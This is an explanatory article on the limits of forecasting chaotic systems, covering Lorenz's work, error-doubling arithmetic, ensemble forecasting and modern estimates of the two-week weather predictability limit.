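# Forecasting chaotic systems: the limits set by imperfect initial conditions, and the use of probabilistic ensembles

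## Why one forecast of a chaotic system is not enough

In a chaotic system, small differences in the present state grow into large differences later, so even a very accurate measurement of the present supports a useful forecast for only a limited time. The weather is the best-studied case. A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses the physics of moving, heated air to calculate later states. The estimate is always slightly wrong, and the error grows as the calculation proceeds, until the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a weather map picked at random from the same season. Since the 1990s, weather services have therefore run the calculation many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Forecasters base the stated probability of rain on the share of members that produce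 rain.

The same difficulty arises well outside meteorology. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) attributes the gaps in the asteroid belt to chaos and cites a study suggesting that the healthy human heartbeat is chaotic. But the theory of forecasting chaotic systems developed largely around weather. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist whose work established chaos as a field of study, thought people had put more systematic effort into predicting weather than anything else.

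### What makes a system chaotic

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment. A simple pendulum needs only two numbers, the position and velocity of the bob. For the atmosphere, the list would have to include wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the state is a point in an abstract space, and the point traces a path called a trajectory as the system changes. The state from which a forecast starts is called the initial conditions, and a forecast can start from any moment.

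A rule is deterministic if it gives every state exactly one possible future. This is a property of the equations, whether or not nature itself is deterministic. Chaos is surprising because it occurs under deterministic rules. No definition of chaos has satisfied everyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) discusses several and lists counterexamples to them. For forecasting, it is enough to define chaos by four properties besides determinism.

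A chaotic system must follow a nonlinear rule, meaning that effects are not simply proportional to causes. Its behaviour must stay within bounds and be aperiodic, never settling into a repeating cycle. It must also show sensitive dependence on initial conditions, so that two trajectories that start almost together end up as different as two states picked at random.

The definition of chaos requires trajectories to stay bounded because growing errors and non-repeating values are not enough to make a system chaotic. Under the rule "multiply by 1.1", any error grows by a tenth at every step and the numbers never repeat, but the system is not chaotic because the numbers grow without limit. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate while remaining in the same limited region. This can happen only if the rule keeps stretching groups of neighbouring states and folding them back, much as a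 baker stretches and folds dough.

Sensitive dependence also means that even a very small initial error eventually becomes large. Lorenz (1993), in *The Essence of Chaos*, compares two systems in which a difference of one unit grows to a hundred. In the first, a difference of a hundredth of a unit grows only to one unit, so more careful measurement reduces the final error in proportion. In the second, which is the only chaotic one, the hundredth also grows to a hundred units but takes longer. His everyday example is an old pinball machine without flippers, where the angle between the paths of two balls can easily increase tenfold at each pin. If a player who can judge the ball's direction to about a degree buys electronic equipment that measures it to a thousandth of a degree, the equipment extends the prediction by two or three pins.

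### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Lorenz discovered this by accident while testing a claim about statistical forecasting. In the late 1950s many forecasters used linear statistical formulas, in which tomorrow's temperature in New York might be a constant times today's in Chicago, plus similar terms. Some of them believed that no other method could do better. To test this, Lorenz needed artificial weather from a nonlinear system, so he programmed a greatly simplified atmosphere with twelve variables on a Royal McBee LGP-30, a desk-sized computer. He also needed weather that did not repeat itself, which he got by making the heating vary with longitude as well as latitude.

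Lorenz's program advanced in six-hour steps and printed its variables once per simulated day, rounded to three decimal places to fit on one line. Some time before a 1960 symposium in Tokyo, he wanted to look at one stretch more closely, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later, after two simulated months, the output looked nothing like the original run. He suspected a weak vacuum tube but found no sudden break when he compared the two printouts. The new numbers at first repeated the old ones, then differed by a unit or so in the last decimal place, then in the place before it, with the differences doubling roughly every four days. "The initial round-off errors were the culprits," Lorenz wrote. The timing is consistent with this explanation. An error in the third decimal place has to grow about a thousandfold to swamp the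 first, which takes ten doublings, or forty days, and Lorenz remembered the resemblance vanishing "somewhere in the second month".

The rounded run was just as representative of the model's weather as the original, even though a computer rounds its numbers at every step and neither run was a true solution of the equations. Motter and Campbell explain this by shadowing, which means that for a given stretch of time, some exact trajectory from a slightly different starting point stays close to the computed one.

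For publication Lorenz wanted the simplest system that behaved this way. His colleague Barry Saltzman showed him seven equations for convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, with one solution that refused to settle down. Four of the variables soon shrank to almost nothing, and Lorenz kept the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gives them as

dX/dt = −σX + σY

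dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

with σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. X measures how vigorously the fluid turns over, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The products XZ and XY make the system nonlinear. The number r measures the strength of the heating, and steady convection becomes unstable once it passes about 24.74. There was some luck in the choice of σ, which compares the fluid's viscosity with its ability to conduct heat. Saltzman had picked a value suited to water. With the value for air, Lorenz later remarked, the solutions would have been periodic and he would probably have passed them over.

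A computed trajectory spirals outward around one state of steady convection until its swings carry it over to the other. It circles that state one or more times and crosses back, with no pattern in the number of circuits. Plotted in three dimensions, the trajectory covers a thin two-lobed shape, the Lorenz attractor, onto which trajectories from elsewhere soon converge. Any small region of starting points flattens to 0.00007 of its volume during one circuit, but the points keep separating along the attractor's surface.

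The 1963 paper's general argument does not depend on these particular equations. A bounded system with a finite number of variables must eventually come very close to an earlier state. If small differences did not grow, the system would then keep following its earlier path, and its behaviour would be periodic or nearly so. A bounded system that never repeats itself in this way must therefore magnify small differences. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere is such a system, no method can precisely forecast the sufficiently distant future. He could not determine from his equations whether that limit was a few days or a few centuries.

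### Growth of an error, worked by hand

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) shows the same behaviour. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The sequence can be continued indefinitely and, for almost every starting value, never repeats. A second sequence starts one millionth higher, at 0.300001.

| Step | Started at 0.300000 | Started at 0.300001 | Difference |
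|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.000454 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 19 | 0.379 | 0.008 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

By step 19 or 20 the difference is comparable to the whole range, and knowing one sequence does not help in guessing the other. The difference grows unevenly. Each step multiplies a small difference at x by the factor |4 − 8x|, which is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to zero in the middle. Between steps 16 and 17, the difference shrinks from 0.071 to 0.027 because both numbers are near one half at step 16.

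On average, though, the error doubles with each step. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step just doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million.

The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, expresses this average as a rate. While a difference d stays small, it grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

and a positive λ is the commonest working test for chaos. For the map, λ is the long-run average of the logarithm of |4 − 8x|, which comes to ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by λ, here exactly one step. Turning the formula round gives the time until an error reaches some size D that a forecaster can no longer tolerate:

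t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(D/d(0))

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' accuracy, so measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by about ten doubling times of the error. In the map and in the 1963 equations, a more accurate starting point always extends the forecast somewhat. This may not be true of the atmosphere if the butterfly effect of Lorenz's later work holds there.

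The map is closely related to the convection equations. Lorenz noticed that the highest value of Z on one circuit of the attractor almost exactly determines the highest value on the next. He idealised this relation as a rule that doubles every error once per circuit, and a change of variable turns that rule into 4x(1 − x). The 2025 paper *Time-lagged recurrence* gives 1/λ for the Lorenz system as 1.1 time units, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Errors therefore double in about 0.76 time units, which agrees rather well with the idealisation, since one circuit takes about 0.7.

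The Lyapunov exponent needs more caution when applied to real weather, because strictly it describes infinitely small errors followed for an infinitely long time. When meteorologists quote a doubling time, they usually mean how long the difference between two model runs, or between a forecast and the truth, takes to double when errors are of realistic size.

### Some starting points are better than others

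An average rate of error growth does not show how reliable a forecast will be on a given day, because the growth depends on the system's starting state. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with a small ring of starting points on the Lorenz attractor, each consistent with the measurements. From one starting position, the ring moves along the attractor without growing. From a somewhat lower position, it distorts into a banana shape and then a boomerang, and it becomes unclear whether the real system will cross to the other lobe. A ring that starts almost midway between the lobes breaks up across both, and the forecast is soon worthless. The equations and the size of the initial uncertainty are the same in all three cases.

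A system can be predictable even when it is about to change. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, show a ring whose points all cross to the other lobe together, so a forecaster could confidently predict a change of regime. They conclude that predictability can itself be predicted. Predictability also varies in the atmosphere. According to *The hammam effect*, a study of predictability in a warming climate, a steady eastward flow over the middle latitudes is easier to forecast than the breakdown of a "blocked" pattern, in which the usual eastward progress of weather systems has stalled.

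A single run shows none of this, because a forecast from one point in the ring looks equally precise whether the forecasts from neighbouring points stay close to it or scatter.

### From observations to a forecast

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, with errors, and leave large gaps. Forecasters fill the gaps using data assimilation, which combines new observations with a previous forecast and takes account of the uncertainty of each (Met Office, 2025). The result is called the analysis, and it is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's present state. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, makes a new global analysis every six hours. Because each analysis is based partly on an earlier forecast, its errors can come from the model as well as from the measurements.

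The model then divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores one value of each quantity per box, as though the air inside were uniform. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the boxes were once 208 km across in 19 layers, and the full state took fewer than a million numbers. With boxes of 9 km, 137 layers and 51 forecasts at a time, ECMWF counts 452 billion numbers, or nearly nine billion for each forecast. Each forecast is still a trajectory, as in Lorenz's three equations, but in a space with billions of dimensions.

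The computer also advances time in steps. In the simplest scheme, it works out how fast each number is changing, multiplies that rate by a short interval, adds the result to the old value and repeats. Lorenz used a slightly better version that averages the rates at the beginning and end of the step. Modern schemes are far more elaborate, but they still calculate each new state from the last one, so errors in one state carry into the next.

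### Scoring the result

When the day arrives, forecasters compare the forecast with the new analysis. Two scores do most of the work. The root-mean-square error squares the error at each grid point, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[ Σ w(f − a)² / Σ w ]

Here f is the forecast value, a is the analysed value, and w is a weight that typically accounts for the area each grid point represents. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. For example, temperature errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees average 2 degrees but have a root-mean-square error of about 2.6 degrees.

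Anomaly correlation asks whether the forecast put the unusual weather in the right places. A plain correlation would flatter every forecast, since any model can tell that the poles are colder than the tropics. So forecasters first subtract climatology, c, the long-run average for the place and season, and correlate what remains:

ACC = Σ w(f − c)(a − c) / √[ Σ w(f − c)² · Σ w(a − c)² ]

A perfect match of patterns scores 1 and no relation scores 0. The score does not depend on amplitude, so a forecast whose anomalies were all half the correct size would still score 1. This is one reason to use the root-mean-square error alongside it.

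By convention, a forecast is considered useful as long as its anomaly correlation (ACC) is at least 0.6. ECMWF (2015) says that this threshold comes from experience and marks the limit of skill in placing the largest weather patterns, and that at 0.5 the error equals that of forecasting climatology. If forecast and real anomalies have the same typical size s, the forecast's mean squared error is 2s²(1 − ACC) and climatology's is s², so the two are equal at an ACC of 0.5. At 0.6, the forecast's root-mean-square error is only about 11 per cent below climatology's, so the threshold is not demanding. Chaos eventually reduces every single forecast's ACC to zero, where its error is about 41 per cent larger than climatology's, because the forecast still puts storms in definite places after it has lost any information about where they will be.

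### What the other runs are for

An ensemble is a practical version of Palmer's ring. ECMWF's current ensemble has 50 members with altered starting states and a control that starts from the unaltered analysis. Its medium-range forecasts cover 15 days. Until recently, ECMWF called its main single forecast "HRES". Its *Forecaster User Guide* declared the name obsolete in May 2026, and the same run is now the ensemble's control.

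Forecasters can average the ensemble members. The average keeps features that the members share and blurs those that differ, such as a storm that appears in a different place in each member, so the forecast moves towards climatology as predictability declines. ECMWF finds that anomaly correlation typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9 for the control forecast and around day 10 for the ensemble mean. However, the mean is smoother than any weather that could really occur and tends to weaken the extremes that people most need to hear about.

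The disagreement among an ensemble's forecasts is itself valuable. A small spread suggests that the atmosphere is in one of its predictable states, a large spread suggests that it is not, and a split into groups suggests distinct possible outcomes. In October 1987 the BBC forecaster Michael Fish told viewers not to worry about a rumoured hurricane, shortly before a violent storm struck England. He had only one forecast, and it showed no sign of the storm. Slingo and Palmer compare that forecast with a 50-member ensemble for the same night, with a lead time of 66 hours. The members differ widely, but a substantial fraction of them develop a deep depression, and Slingo and Palmer think that Fish might well have issued a warning if he had had such a forecast. Because this is a reconstruction of a single failed forecast, it does not show how often an ensemble would have led to false alarms.

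## Working out how far ahead a forecast can reach

If forecast errors doubled at a steady rate, three numbers would settle how far ahead a forecast could reach: the error at the start, the largest error its user can tolerate, and the doubling time. The horizon, meaning the lead time at which the forecast stops being useful, would be

horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

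This is the formula already used for 4x(1 − x), with the doubling time in place of the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose errors double every two days and the user can tolerate an error 32 times the initial one. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the horizon is ten days. If better observations halve the initial error, the tolerable error is 64 times the initial one and the horizon is twelve days. Each further halving adds two days.

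If errors double at a steady rate, a small enough initial error allows a forecast to reach any distance ahead. In this example, a forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error about 10⁵³ times smaller, which no instrument will ever achieve. As Brisch and Kantz (2019) put it formally in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, the horizon goes to infinity as the initial error goes to zero. Whether weather forecasts have a fixed limit therefore depends on whether errors keep doubling at the same rate when they are very small.

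### Why smaller errors may grow faster

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that they do not. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to waves thousands of kilometres long, and the smaller ones change faster. Palmer recounts a 1972 talk in which Lorenz explained the idea informally. Errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double every three days or so. Errors in the clouds inside those systems double faster, and errors in turbulent eddies smaller than the clouds double faster still. Because all these motions affect one another, an error in the eddies soon causes errors in the forecast of the cloud, then of the air around it, and eventually of the whole storm's position.

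The talk's title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People often use "butterfly effect" for any sensitive dependence on initial conditions, including that of the three 1963 equations. Here it means only the 1969 claim that errors spread from small scales to large so fast that shrinking the initial errors cannot extend the forecast past a finite limit.

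Palmer shows with simple arithmetic how such a limit can arise. Imagine perfect observations and a model that can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. The remaining error comes from treating the air inside each grid box as uniform. A bigger computer halves the width of the boxes, which confines the error to smaller scales. But if errors at the newly resolved scales double in half the time, the improvement adds only 3.5 days, not another seven. The next halving adds 1.75 days and the one after that 0.875:

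7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days

The total approaches 14 days but never passes it. Halving 10 km boxes ten times would shrink them to about 10 metres and bring the horizon within ten minutes of the limit. Lorenz calculated limits of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

Palmer reconciles this limit with the deterministic equations of fluid motion, under which a perfect starting state should fix the whole future, by treating zero error as a special case. A forecast with exactly zero error could run indefinitely, but any error, however small, stops it at the same horizon. In the 1963 equations, reducing the initial error can always extend the forecast further.

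### The slope of the energy spectrum

Palmer's factor of one half is a convenient assumption. The real factor depends on how the wind's kinetic energy divides among motions of different sizes. Meteorologists describe this with an energy spectrum, E(k), where k is the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so large k means small motions. Over much of its range the spectrum follows a power law, and the two exponents that matter are −5/3 and −3.

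A rough calculation shows why. The typical speed v of motions with wavenumber k satisfies v² ≈ kE(k), and a motion of that size changes beyond recognition in about the time air takes to cross it, which is proportional to 1/(kv). If E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), this time is proportional to k^(−2/3), so motions half the size change in 63 per cent of the time. The gains from successive halvings are then proportional to 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, which adds up to about 2.7. If E(k) falls off as k^(−3), the crossing time is the same at every size, so each halving gains as much as the one before and the total has no limit.

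With the factor of 0.63, Palmer's seven days would grow to about 19 days instead of 14, so the existence of a limit is more certain than its value.

The real atmosphere's spectrum has both slopes, close to −3 for weather systems thousands of kilometres across and about −5/3 at scales smaller than roughly 400 km. Judt (2018) points out in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* that the large systems would be predictable without limit on their own. But they share the atmosphere with thunderstorms and other small motions whose predictability is limited. When Judt wrote, it was still unclear whether a theory of idealised turbulence applies to this mixture.

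Brisch and Kantz describe the same behaviour without referring to turbulence. Let E now stand for the size of the error, and suppose that its growth rate is not constant but equals aE^(−β), which becomes very large as E becomes small. The horizon is then

horizon = (E_tol^β − E₀^β) / (aβ)

where E₀ is the initial error and E_tol the tolerable one. As E₀ shrinks to zero, the horizon rises only to E_tol^β/(aβ). They fitted this rule to earlier experiments with the American Global Forecast System and found a = 0.1 per day and β = 0.63, with errors measured as a share of their maximum. The table compares the fitted rule with steady doubling every two days, when the user tolerates errors right up to the maximum.

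| Initial error, as a share of the maximum | Horizon with steady two-day doubling | Horizon with the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/10,000 | 26.6 days | 15.8 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days | 15.9 days |

Under the fitted rule, an error at a tenth of the maximum doubles in about two days, and one at a thousandth doubles in less than three hours. The fit is suggestive, but the evidence is limited. Brisch and Kantz read their data points off another team's published graph, and their plot goes no lower than a thousandth of the maximum, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolation.

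They also built an artificial system to make the effect easy to follow. It has five coupled levels, each a small chaotic system ten times smaller and twice as fast as the one above. A tiny error first grows at the rate of the fastest level. Once that level is completely wrong, the error grows through the next one up at half the speed, and so on to the top. But there is no level below the fifth, so an error too small to fill that level grows at a constant rate, as in ordinary chaos. Every weather model has the same property, because its grid has a smallest box. A simulation can therefore show the horizon levelling off over the range of errors that its grid can represent, but it cannot prove that the limit is absolute. When Palmer wrote in 2024, mathematicians had not proved it from the equations of fluid motion either. The problem is related to the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize question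 about whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

### How an error in one cloud reaches the whole hemisphere

In the atmosphere, small-scale errors grow fast mainly because of moist convection, the rising of warm, damp air that produces showers and thunderstorms. When water vapour condenses it releases heat, which makes the air rise faster and draws in more vapour. A tiny difference in temperature can determine whether a storm forms in one place or in the next valley. In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*, Sun and Zhang (2016) simulated idealised storm systems with and without moisture. In dry air, reducing the initial errors kept extending the forecast's reach, but in moist air with strong convection, errors spread rapidly from small scales to large.

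Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, set out the usual account of this spread, which has three stages:

1. Tiny errors grow extremely fast where air is convecting and releasing heat. Within 6 to 12 hours, the simulated clouds bear no relation to the true ones.
2. The errors leave the storms, carried by gravity waves (ripples of rising and sinking air) and by the air that flows out of the cloud tops. The disturbed winds then adjust to the balance between pressure and the Earth's rotation that governs large weather systems.
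3. The balanced errors grow along with those systems until even planet-sized patterns are wrong, after about two weeks.

Today's forecasts skip the first two stages. Their initial errors are already large enough, and broad enough, to grow directly with the weather systems.

Judt's simulations show the whole sequence. After 12 hours, errors appear along the tropical rain belt and along fronts, in narrow bands that match the bands of rain. Over the next two days the bands merge and spread beyond the rainy areas, and by day 5 the errors cover the entire troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens. In this later period, errors grow at all scales at once, with a peak at the scale of the storms themselves, rather than moving steadily from small scales to larger ones. But at first they grow fastest at the smallest scales, and their growth slows steadily over the first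 two days, as Lorenz's argument requires.

### Measuring the limit with twin forecasts

The practical limit of prediction is how far ahead forecasts can reach with today's observations and models. The intrinsic limit is how far they could reach with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect initial conditions. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit for the middle latitudes at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. That figure comes from forecast records, which cannot be used to measure the intrinsic limit because no forecast has ever started from nearly perfect initial conditions.

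Researchers estimate the intrinsic limit with twin experiments. They run one model from two very similar states and track the difference between the runs, which Lorenz (1982) described as the error a forecaster would make by assuming one state was correct when the other was. The forecast has lost all its value when this difference saturates, meaning that the two runs are as unlike each other as two states picked at random from the same season. Because the same model produces both runs, model error does not contribute to the difference. But the estimated limit applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow there as they do in the model.

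For a long time, global models had a serious weakness. Their grid boxes were more than 10 km across, too coarse to simulate thunderstorms directly, so they represented convection by approximate formulas. Judt used a grid spacing of 4 km, which needed almost 37 million cells to cover the globe. The control run covered three weeks of October and November 2012. Judt restarted it at three dates, each time adding random noise to the temperatures. The noise was typically a hundredth of a degree, far smaller than any observational error.

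The energy of the difference at first doubled in less than an hour. At that stage, halving the initial error would have extended the forecast by less than an hour. Between days 3 and 10, the doubling time averaged about 1.6 days. The error saturated on day 17, but only one of the three pairs ran long enough to reach that point, so Judt gives the limit as two to three weeks and warns against taking the 17 days literally.

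Zhang and colleagues compared the two limits directly. They ran ECMWF's 9 km model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date, one ensemble of ten members had initial differences as large as the real uncertainty in the analysis, and another had differences a tenth as large. The realistic differences saturated after 10 to 12 days, and the reduced ones after 14 to 15. A single pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid showed much the same error growth over ten days.

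One of their cases illustrates the loss of information. On 8 January 2016, most of northern Europe was more than five degrees colder than normal, while most of the United States was near normal. The control forecast, started 15 days earlier, missed the European cold. A second run, whose starting state differed from the control's by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the control differed from the real weather.

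The limit is much shorter for small features. In the ensembles with reduced initial differences, errors saturated in less than 3 days for motions smaller than 200 km, less than 5 days below 400 km and less than 10 days below 1,000 km. A forecast for day 8 may correctly place a low-pressure system but contain no information about the showers inside it.

Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation adapted from Lorenz's work:

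dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its saturated value, measured as energy, and a is the growth rate set by large weather systems. The factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as saturation approaches. The constant b stands for errors that small-scale processes such as convection keep feeding in from below. Without b, a very small error takes an arbitrarily long time to grow. With b, the time to reach a level ε* is finite even when the initial error is zero:

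t = [1/(a + b)] · ln[(aε* + b) / (b(1 − ε*))]

The equation implies that cutting the initial error further, to a ten-billionth of saturation, would add perhaps only hours or minutes to the forecast. This result extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data, since the smallest errors in the actual ensembles were about a ten-thousandth of saturation. The form of the equation guarantees a finite limit whenever b is positive.

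### How much is left to gain

Another way to look for the limit is to reduce the initial error in steps and see when further reductions stop extending the forecast. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, did this for 12 dates spread over a year. For each date they took five samples of the current uncertainty in the analysis and scaled them to 100, 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 per cent of their size. They then ran the German ICON model from each and timed how long the difference between members took to reach half the climatological variance of the high-level winds. The 40 km grid was too coarse for individual storms, so they added random variations to the model's convection formulas to imitate the storms.

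Nearly perfect initial conditions lengthened the forecast by 4 to 5 days, and cutting the error by 90 per cent achieved almost all of that gain. A 90 per cent cut is 3.3 halvings, so each halving added 1.2 to 1.5 days. This is close to the doubling times of 1.2 to 1.7 days that Judt cites from modern global models, as the formula for steady doubling predicts. The formula fails once the error falls below a tenth of today's level. Reducing the error from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent of that level is another 6.6 halvings, which should have added eight to ten days but added very little.

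The main cause of error growth changes at the same point. Selz and colleagues found that with errors of today's size, most of the growth takes place in the large-scale, swirling motions of dry air. Once errors fall to about a tenth of today's, heat release in convection becomes the main cause, and the butterfly effect starts to limit how far ahead a forecast can reach. When they left out the random variations in convection, forecasts from very accurate initial conditions lasted 5 to 10 per cent longer. Models that represent convection too smoothly may therefore overestimate the limit.

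Selz and Craig later repeated the exercise in finer steps, using ten sizes of initial error and ICON grids of 20, 40 and 80 km. At every resolution, the forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the error fell to about a tenth, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All these runs began on one June day with strong storms over North America, but they covered the whole globe and so included winter weather. Weather models trained on past data produced different and conflicting results.

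These 12 to 13 days are consistent with Judt's 17, because the two experiments used different thresholds. Selz and Craig called a forecast useless when the energy of the difference reached a quarter of its saturated value, whereas Judt waited for full saturation. From a quarter of saturation, the energy must still double twice, and the second doubling is slow. Published limits for weather forecasts often differ only because their thresholds do.

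All these experiments imply that forecasts of large weather systems can still improve by several days. Zhang and colleagues infer that cutting the initial error by 20 per cent could gain about one day, and cutting it by 50 per cent about two. A seven-day forecast is now as accurate as a four-day forecast was 30 years ago, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024). The remaining gain is therefore somewhat larger than the three days gained over that period through work on observations, models and computers.

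### Where the two-week figure came from

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the idea that weather is unpredictable beyond two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others for the US National Academy of Sciences, though many accounts credit Lorenz. The panel wanted to know whether a worldwide observing experiment was feasible, and it collected twin experiments from the few global models that then existed. In the model it considered most realistic, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa in Los Angeles, errors doubled in about five days. The panel concluded from this that the limit was about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

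The results behind that conclusion varied a good deal. In one set of runs, the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial disturbance. In Joseph Smagorinsky's model, small errors hardly grew for a month, because the simulated weather was nearly periodic, and then began to double every six or seven days. Smagorinsky argued in 1969 that the limit was at least three weeks.

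Shen and colleagues conclude that the two-week limit is an empirical rule, comparable to Moore's law in computing, "rather than constituting fundamental physics". This seems right for the 1966 figure. If errors double every five days, they grow only sevenfold in two weeks, so the figure depended on how large an initial error the panel had in mind. A smaller initial error would have given a longer forecast, and nothing in the calculation implied a fixed limit that better observations could not extend.

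But the case for a limit no longer rests on that calculation. Errors in modern models double three or four times as fast as in 1966, and the initial errors are much smaller, so it is partly luck that both calculations give about two weeks. The modern argument depends on how the forecast horizon levels off as the initial error shrinks, which the experiments of the 1960s could not have shown. Lorenz (1975) called the old models very crude but thought they represented fairly well the main source of unpredictability, which is the wind's transport of the air's properties, including its motion.

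Shen and colleagues also criticise the 1969 model, and this criticism is more convincing. The model consists of 21 linear equations, which Lorenz derived from a two-dimensional flow. It treats every place and direction alike, and has no friction and no baroclinic instability, through which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. In a passage they quote, Lorenz suggested an intrinsic range of perhaps three weeks but said that this rested on "a number of assumptions which cannot be rigorously defended".

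A more technical difficulty is that two-dimensional flow of this kind should have a −3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems, but the results Lorenz emphasised used −5/3, the slope that produces a limit. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, rebuilt the model so that it could use different equations, each with its natural spectrum. Predictability was unlimited with the two-dimensional equation and its −3 spectrum, but finite with another set of equations whose natural spectrum is −5/3. The connection between slope and limit therefore held, although Lorenz had not been justified in assuming the shallow slope at large scales.

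*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) went further, suggesting from calculations of two-dimensional flow without friction that the full set of interactions among many small motions can make the large-scale flow more predictable, not less. This is a good reason to be careful about applying conclusions from a simplified model to the atmosphere. The same caution applies to the paper's own model, which leaves out the three-dimensional, heat-releasing convection that drives the early growth of errors in detailed simulations.

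Those simulations are the best reply to all these criticisms. The models of Judt and of Zhang and colleagues include friction, moisture, baroclinic instability and real geography, and tiny errors in them still grow much faster than large ones. Selz and Craig cite a 2019 study by Selz as further support. It is still unclear how the even smaller motions that no global model resolves would change the limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that these motions could extend it, but think it more likely that finer models will show faster error growth, which would make two weeks slightly optimistic.

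### Whether butterflies matter today

Durran and Gingrich (2014) made a different objection in a paper subtitled "Why butterflies are not of practical importance". They examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. These large-scale errors may often be the main limit on forecasts, even of features only tens or hundreds of kilometres across. If so, disturbances as small as a butterfly's wingbeat make no practical difference to a forecast that starts with a broad trough of low pressure slightly out of place.

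The later experiments support this. Selz and colleagues found that the butterfly effect is unimportant on average at today's level of error, and according to the Mainz account of their work, even a severe thunderstorm would not upset the current forecast for the next few days. The objection is to the idea that the butterfly effect limits present forecasts, and it does not change the intrinsic limit. In practice, it means that improving measurements of large-scale winds, temperatures and pressures should come before trying to observe every cloud.

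Selz and Craig suggest that errors from small scales could matter much more than average in some rare situations, such as large outbreaks of storms over North America or the change of a tropical cyclone into a middle-latitude storm. Both can spoil forecasts far downstream.

### What remains predictable for longer

All the limits so far concern a single forecast of the weather at a particular moment. An ensemble can still be useful after its members no longer agree on where the storms are, provided that some outcome is more common among them than in climatology. Zhang and colleagues use the term "forecast skill horizon" for the lead time at which an ensemble stops outperforming the climatological distribution. They note that it can exceed two weeks for some large-scale, slowly varying quantities. In 2015, Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF estimated this horizon at up to about 23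 days.

Predictability also differs between parts of the atmosphere. In Judt's simulations, errors stayed smaller in the tropics than elsewhere, and in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, they had not saturated after 20 days. Patterns more than about 8,000 km across also kept their shape, but many of them are permanent features of the climate that a forecaster could predict from past records alone.

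Averages over time can be forecast much further ahead than the weather on a single day. As an invented example, suppose that a region's temperature on any day is the sum of a slow part, with a typical size of 1 degree, and day-to-day weather, with a typical size of 4 degrees. Someone who knew the slow part exactly could explain only 1/17 of the variance of a single day's temperature, about 6 per cent. If the weather changes character every five days or so, a 90-day season contains 18 roughly independent spells, and averaging over the season shrinks their contribution to 4/√18, or about 0.94 degrees. The same knowledge of the slow part then explains 53 per cent of the variance of the seasonal average. The percentage rises because much of the unpredictable weather cancels out in the average, even though the forecaster knows no more about any one day.

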